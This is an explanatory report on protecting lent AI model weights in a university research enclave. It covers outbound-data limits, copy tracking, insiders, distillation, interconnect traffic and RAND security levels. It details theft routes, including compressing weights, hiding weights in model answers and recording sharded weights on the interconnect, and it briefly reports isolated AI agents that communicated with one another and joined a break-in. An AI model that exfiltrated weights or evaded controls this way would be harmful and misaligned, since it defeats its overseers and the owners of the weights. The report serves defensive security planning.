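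Weights lent for research even have two advantages over patient records. Researchers usually want to take away measurements of the model, not the model itself, and the file is so large that it is hard to get out through a slow connection. But the enclave protects the weights only if six premises are true:

1. The operator can find every copy.
2. Few people need access, and an agreement binds all of them.
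3. Those people can do their work inside.
4. The operator can check whatever leaves.
5. The operator can isolate the computation from the rest of the cluster.
6. The controls suit the attacker.

If one assumption behind the case for enclaves is false, that may be enough for someone to steal the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research institute RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights and points out that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

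### How much a limit on outgoing data helps

On an open cluster with a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier examples in less than two minutes:

140 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 112 seconds

If the enclave let out only 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 140 days, which gives staff a good chance of noticing. But 200 megabytes of patient records, enough for 500,000 people at 400 bytes each, could leave on the first day without exceeding that limit. The last column of the table uses a much stricter limit of 1.4 gigabytes a year, or 1 per cent of the model's size.

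| File | Size | No limit, 10 gigabits per second | 1 gigabyte a day | 1.4 gigabytes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, two bytes per parameter | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 140 days | 100 years |
| Model, half a byte per parameter | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 35 days | 25 years |
| Adapter from fine-tuning | 550 MB | Less than a second | Same day | 143 days |
| Patient table | 200 MB | Less than a second | Same day | 52 days |

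The second row matters because a thief does not need the model at full precision. RAND advises operators to assume that a thief will take half a byte per parameter, since models still work fairly well at that size. The thief may find other savings too, so RAND suggests setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller in total than they are in memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards can make the file 10 to 100 times smaller than standard practice suggests. A tenfold reduction from the original 140 gigabytes would cut the 140 days to 14.

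The strict limit comes from RAND, which suggests that researchers could run any code on the weights if less than 1 per cent of the model's size can leave in a year. For a stronger level of security, it suggests a hardware-enforced limit of about 5 per cent a year covering every connection. By comparison, 1 gigabyte a day adds up to 261 per cent of the 140-gigabyte model's size in a year, enough for two and a half copies.

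RAND was considering models of a terabyte or more, and its rate limits work less well for smaller ones. In one of its examples, each approved researcher gets 1 gigabyte a month, with at most 50 accounts. A thief who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months to take a terabyte but only three weeks to take the 35-gigabyte version of the campus model. RAND acknowledges that limiting the rate may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous. A university should therefore set the limit as a share of the smallest useful version of the file and apply it to the whole enclave, not to each user.

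AI companies have published little that a university could copy. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, but gives no rate. The company expected to lower the limits until stealing a model before staff noticed would be very difficult, and thought it might eventually have to move weights to networks with no outside connection. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research systems can connect only to outside addresses it has approved. The two methods complement each other because one limits how fast data can leave and the other limits where it can go.

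Even the experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would not work and would severely disrupt legitimate use. The disruption depends on the research. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study the numbers that pass between a model's layers. If the model has 80 layers and each produces 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, one token generates:

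80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1.3 million bytes

At 1 gigabyte a day, the researcher could export the numbers for only about 760 tokens, or fewer than 600 words. She would have to do her analysis inside the enclave and export the graphs.

### Finding every copy

A hospital can often name the few folders that hold an extract of its records. Copies of model weights accumulate faster because ordinary AI software makes them automatically. If the student fine-tunes the whole model for a week and saves a checkpoint every hour, she creates 168 versions totaling 23.5 terabytes. A program that serves the model may keep its own copy on the node's local disk. Colleagues may make smaller versions for testing, or merge an adapter into the model and save the result under another name.

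Staff could search for copies by comparing each file's fingerprint with that of the original, but this finds only exact duplicates. Changing a single weight or converting the file to another format changes the fingerprint. A search by size would flag thousands of harmless simulation files. On an open cluster, where users can write to scratch space, home directories and local disks, the first premise is probably false within days of the first training run.

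In an enclave, the operator can rely on the weaker claim that staff know every place where a copy could be. If the nodes that run the model can write only to one encrypted file system and to temporary disks that staff wipe between jobs, staff can destroy the key and wipe the disks without finding each file, however many checkpoints the student saves. This also covers converted and merged versions, which a search would miss.

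RAND draws a similar distinction. At the second of its five security levels, researchers may copy weights to other servers, and the organisation searches for copies that break its rules. At the third level, weights stay in a few centrally managed places and researchers cannot freely copy them.

The weaker claim still depends on when the enclave came into use. Destroying the enclave's key will not affect copies made earlier, such as when someone tried the model on the open cluster or a backup ran before staff excluded the folder. The lender also has its own copy and may have other borrowers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* recommends forensic watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the weights that identify where a copy came from. Watermarks could not undo a leak, but the lender could trace one if each borrower received a differently marked file.

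### People, and the programs that act for them

The second premise looks easier for a university to meet than for a company. A project might have a dozen members, whereas hundreds of engineers may work on a commercial model. RAND suggests limits of 100 people who can run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 who can work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can make copies. Some of its experts wanted the total in the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. A campus project could meet even the strictest of these limits, though it would have to count the administrators of the cluster, storage and network along with the researchers.

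An agreement gives those people a strong reason to behave, but it does not prevent theft. Even companies with much stricter technical controls do not claim to stop every insider. Anthropic employees who need access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access then expires. But the company's 2025 standard does not claim to protect against "sophisticated" insiders, defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Nearly every researcher who works with a borrowed model would fit that definition, so a lender would be asking the university to control a risk that the lender did not claim to control at its own offices.

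AI agents are a newer difficulty. Suppose the student asks a coding agent to tidy up her experiment overnight. The agent runs under her account, so the operating system gives it all her permissions and the logs record its actions as hers, although only she has signed the loan agreement. The risk is real, since the evaluation organisation METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated AI agents had communicated with one another and taken part in a break-in at another company.

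Giving each agent its own user ID, with access to the code and the results but not to the weights, would be better than banning agents from the enclave. Researchers increasingly depend on agents, and a ban would be hard to enforce because agents look like any other script. Oak Ridge already gives a person a separate ID for each protected project, so adding IDs for that person's agents would be a small change. The agent would also need to run on a model inside the enclave, because using a model on a company's servers would require an outside connection and send project data over it.

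With separate IDs, the premise becomes plausible again for a small research group. It becomes much less plausible as the number of users grows.

### Work that cannot stay inside

A researcher who measures how a model represents false statements can do everything in the enclave and leave with a few graphs. So can a tester who wants a single score. RAND describes three ways to let such people work without giving them an easy chance to copy the weights:

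- They use a reviewed program that runs the model for them and returns only text or a few other approved outputs.
- They run their own code in an environment that strictly limits how much data can leave.
- They work freely on machines in a room with no outside connection, and nobody may bring in or take out electronic devices.

RAND acknowledges that many existing tools, including popular software for debugging models and studying their internals, satisfy none of these because they give the user full access to the weights. Researchers who study model internals would normally choose the second option, since a reviewed program may not support a new kind of experiment. The third is safest, but students would struggle to debug code without looking anything up online.

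The case doesn't hold for serving a model to many people. Suppose the university wants to offer the borrowed model to 1,000 staff and students. If it gives them all accounts in the enclave, the second premise fails, because access is no longer limited to a few people. If they stay outside and send questions in, the third premise fails, because their work takes place outside and the answers have to leave the enclave.

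An enclave can keep a model's weights inside while its answers leave. This may be enough for a company that lends a model for commercial reasons, since a customer who can ask the model questions doesn't have a copy of it. But keeping the weights inside does not make a model with hazardous abilities safe. If the danger is that the model can explain how to make a virus spread faster, one answer may do the harm.

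### Too many answers to read

If each of those 1,000 people receives 20,000 tokens a day, the model produces 20 million tokens, or about 15 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need 1,000 hours to check one day's answers, so the university would need 125 people reading eight hours a day. The answers take up only about 80 megabytes, so a limit of 1 gigabyte a day would not block them.

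These answers can leak the model in two ways. In the first, an intruder who controls the server hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text. This would be slow on a campus. At 80 megabytes of answers a day, stealing 140 gigabytes would take almost five years even if every byte were stolen data. Commercial services produce far more text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking answers against a second, trusted run of the model could lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adds that such checks can slow bulk theft but cannot close the channel entirely, so small secrets may still get out. The weights are again harder to steal because they are large, but a password or a few patient records would remain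 at risk.

The other way is imitation, also called distillation, which does not require a break-in. Someone asks the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. In 2023 researchers at Stanford spent less than $600 to train a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The examples are about 20 megabytes of text, one seven-thousandth the size of the 140-gigabyte model. In a brief comparison, people rated Alpaca's answers about as highly as the OpenAI model's.

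Researchers at Berkeley found later in 2023 that imitation models had picked up the style of the original much better than its knowledge. But imitations improve when they are trained on more and better answers. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them with worked reasoning from its R1 model, and the smaller models became much better at mathematics. An imitator might also want only one skill, such as designing proteins, and could devote every question to it.

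RAND recommends limiting the number of questions per account and looking for unusual patterns across accounts. With a limit of 100 answers a day, one person would need almost 22 years to collect 800,000 answers but less than a year and a half to collect 52,000. Fifty people who pooled their answers could collect 800,000 in 160 days. The limit is therefore useful only against someone who works alone and wants the answers quickly. Checks for unusual patterns may also miss a careful imitator, whose questions may look like coursework.

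The fourth premise therefore holds for a small project that exports graphs and scores, but not for a model that answers queries from a whole campus. In the small project, a reviewer can refuse a 35-gigabyte file without understanding the weights, and can ask what a smaller file is for.

### Weights on the interconnect

The designers of Göttingen's secure workflow judged that an attacker who intercepted traffic on the interconnect would get little of value. This may be right for a physics simulation, where nodes exchange intermediate results that mean little out of context, but it is wrong for a common way of training large models.

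To train every weight of the 70-billion-parameter model, a typical program needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores several working numbers for each weight:

70 billion × 16 bytes = 1,120 gigabytes

A node with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the program shards the model, giving each node part of the weights. With eight nodes, each one permanently holds 17.5 of the 140 gigabytes of weights. Before computing each layer, a node collects that layer's missing weights from the other seven nodes, and it discards them afterward.

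In one pass through the model, each node receives 122.5 gigabytes of weights from the other nodes and sends out its own 17.5, which together make up the whole model. Someone who recorded one node's traffic in both directions during a single pass could in principle rebuild the model without touching the file system or triggering a limit on data leaving the enclave. They would still have to get the recording out, but the limit might not apply if they did so from an ordinary node on the open side of the cluster.

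Göttingen's partition keys would keep this traffic from nodes outside the group, but not from someone who controls a switch, the fabric manager or a node within the group. Encrypting the traffic would help protect it from someone who controls a switch, but it is unknown how much this would slow a large training run.

Many projects can avoid the problem. Running the model takes little more memory than the 140 gigabytes for the weights, so it fits on one node, and training an adapter usually does too. To speed up the training with eight nodes, the student can keep a complete copy of the original model on each, so that the nodes exchange only updates to the adapter, which is about 550 megabytes. The original weights then cross the network only when a node loads them from storage, and Lustre and GPFS can encrypt them in transit. So the fifth premise holds fairly well for studying or adapting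 a borrowed model, but it is much harder to defend for a university that trains all the weights of a secret model across a shared machine.

### Who is trying to steal it

NIST SP 800-171 and SP 800-234, the overlay for supercomputers, both build on the moderate federal baseline, which is for information whose loss would do serious but not catastrophic harm. NIST acknowledges that the SP 800-171 requirements "are not designed to fully address high-end threats", such as the advanced persistent threat. NIST uses that term for an attacker with the skill and money to try many routes over a long period, adapt to the defences and stay hidden. Many such attackers work for governments.

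NIST published the third revision of SP 800-172, its supplement for these cases, in May 2026. In the draft of that revision, *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information*, Ross and Pillitteri (2025) assume that a skilled attacker will sometimes get in despite the best safeguards, so operators have to limit the damage and recover as well as keep people out. The draft's requirements include a second person's approval for sensitive actions, regular rebuilding of systems from trusted copies, active searches for hidden intruders, and decoys. It also covers "tainting", in which an organisation plants something in its data that raises an alarm if the data turn up elsewhere.

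Few university enclaves have to meet these requirements. They apply only when a federal agency selects them, and NIST does not expect any agency to select them all, according to the final version (Pillitteri and Ross, 2026). The law firm Wiley notes in *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* that the Defense Department used some of the requirements from an earlier revision for the top level of its certification scheme, CMMC. A company that lends weights could also write the requirements into the loan agreement.

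RAND starts with five kinds of attacker and asks what would probably stop each. Its five security levels are cumulative and draw on interviews with 32 experts.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, encrypted weights |
| 2 | Professionals who try easy targets | Weights only on servers, searches for stray copies, outside testing |
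| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | NIST SP 800-171, dedicated machines, no direct reading of the weights, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network except when serving the model, eight independent layers |

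All 110 requirements of SP 800-171 make up only one entry in RAND's level 3, so an enclave can meet them all and still fall short of the level. In a typical enclave, a researcher with permission to use a file can also read and copy it, which RAND rules out for weights. RAND also wants weights kept on machines that do not run less secure applications, so a node that switches between protected and open jobs would probably not qualify, even if it reboots in between. Level 3 also requires a security team of at least two dozen people, while many universities have only a few analysts for the whole campus.

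RAND's levels rest on expert judgement, not tests. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. Work on a standard for that level has since begun with buildings and hardware, which operators have to plan years ahead.

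RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) extends the framework to the know-how behind AI systems. It proposes five parallel levels for techniques and design ideas, which are scattered through code, documents and people's heads. This matters to a lender because researchers who study a model closely may learn how the company built it. An enclave can stop the model file from leaving, but a researcher could still pass on a valuable idea in a short conversation.

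The companies' own claims are also modest. Anthropic aimed its 2025 security measures at criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted state hacking. It excluded states that target the company because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably fell short of even that commitment. (The RSP is Anthropic's policy on managing risks from its models.) A university with a small security team would probably not do better against the same attackers.

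An academic enclave may not have to withstand an attack by a state, because a state has little reason to steal a model that is only slightly better than one it can download. Most weights also lose their value quickly as better models appear, so delaying a theft by several months can be as good as preventing it. Neither point applies to a company's most advanced model or to one that could help make a biological weapon, and for those models the sixth premise is false on nearly any academic cluster today.

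### Controls for a borrowed model

Suppose a company is willing to lend the 70-billion-parameter model to a university for a year so that ten researchers can study it. The university wants to strengthen its enclave, which already meets NIST SP 800-171. Each control below would help against some threats but do little against others.

| Control | Would stop or slow | Would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| One encrypted file system for the model and everything made from it, without snapshots or backups | Forgotten copies; a thief with a disk | A member who copies the file while it is unlocked |
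| Separate nodes, or nodes that reboot before and after each job | Other users; intruders left over from earlier jobs | Administrators who control the system image |
| A reviewed program that runs the model without giving users the file | Copying by a researcher or her AI agent | Imitation from answers |
| A limit on outgoing data, set in network equipment outside the nodes | Bulk theft over the network, even by someone with root on a node | Theft of small files; someone who carries out a disk |
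| Two people's approval for copies, large exports and changes to the limit | One dishonest insider; a single stolen password | Two people who cooperate; an intruder who can bypass the approval system |
| Confidential computing, with checks on the software before the key is released | Remote administrators, and intruders with their passwords | Someone who can open the machine; approved software with a flaw |
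| A daily limit on questions, with logs | One person who collects answers quickly | A patient person or a group |
| A decoy file that looks like the weights | Nothing directly, but it can reveal an intruder | A thief who knows which file is real |

The limit on outgoing data is probably the best place to start. It needs no changes to the researchers' software and still works if an intruder takes over a node. The university could allow 10 megabytes a day for the whole enclave. Exporting the 35-gigabyte version of the model would then take more than nine years, while the ten researchers could each export a megabyte of graphs and scores every day. Two people could approve an occasional larger file. The same limit would be a nuisance for a genomics project, so the model should not share its export channel with other research.

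Separate nodes and a single encrypted file system come next, since an enclave may already have both. The reviewed program is less certain to be worth the effort. It suits researchers who only query the model, but they could usually use the company's own service. The main reason to borrow weights is to study the model's internals. Researchers doing that have to run their own code instead of the reviewed program, so the university would rely more heavily on the limit on outgoing data.

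A developer that lends its model weights will also set conditions. Anthropic requires outside organisations that host its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including approval for access, code review by more than one person, separation from other systems, audit logs and simulated attacks by outside testers. Its published list does not include a limit on outgoing data, but a university could offer one.

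Before the real weights arrive, the university could fill a 140-gigabyte file with random numbers and ask a tester with an ordinary researcher's account to copy it out of the enclave. In a second test, the tester could start with root access on one node. If the tester gets the file out, staff can close the route before the loan begins.

A lender that mainly fears criminals or a careless student could reasonably lend the weights to a university that passes both tests. If it fears a government that wants this particular model, it would do better to keep the weights and run the researchers' code on its own machines.
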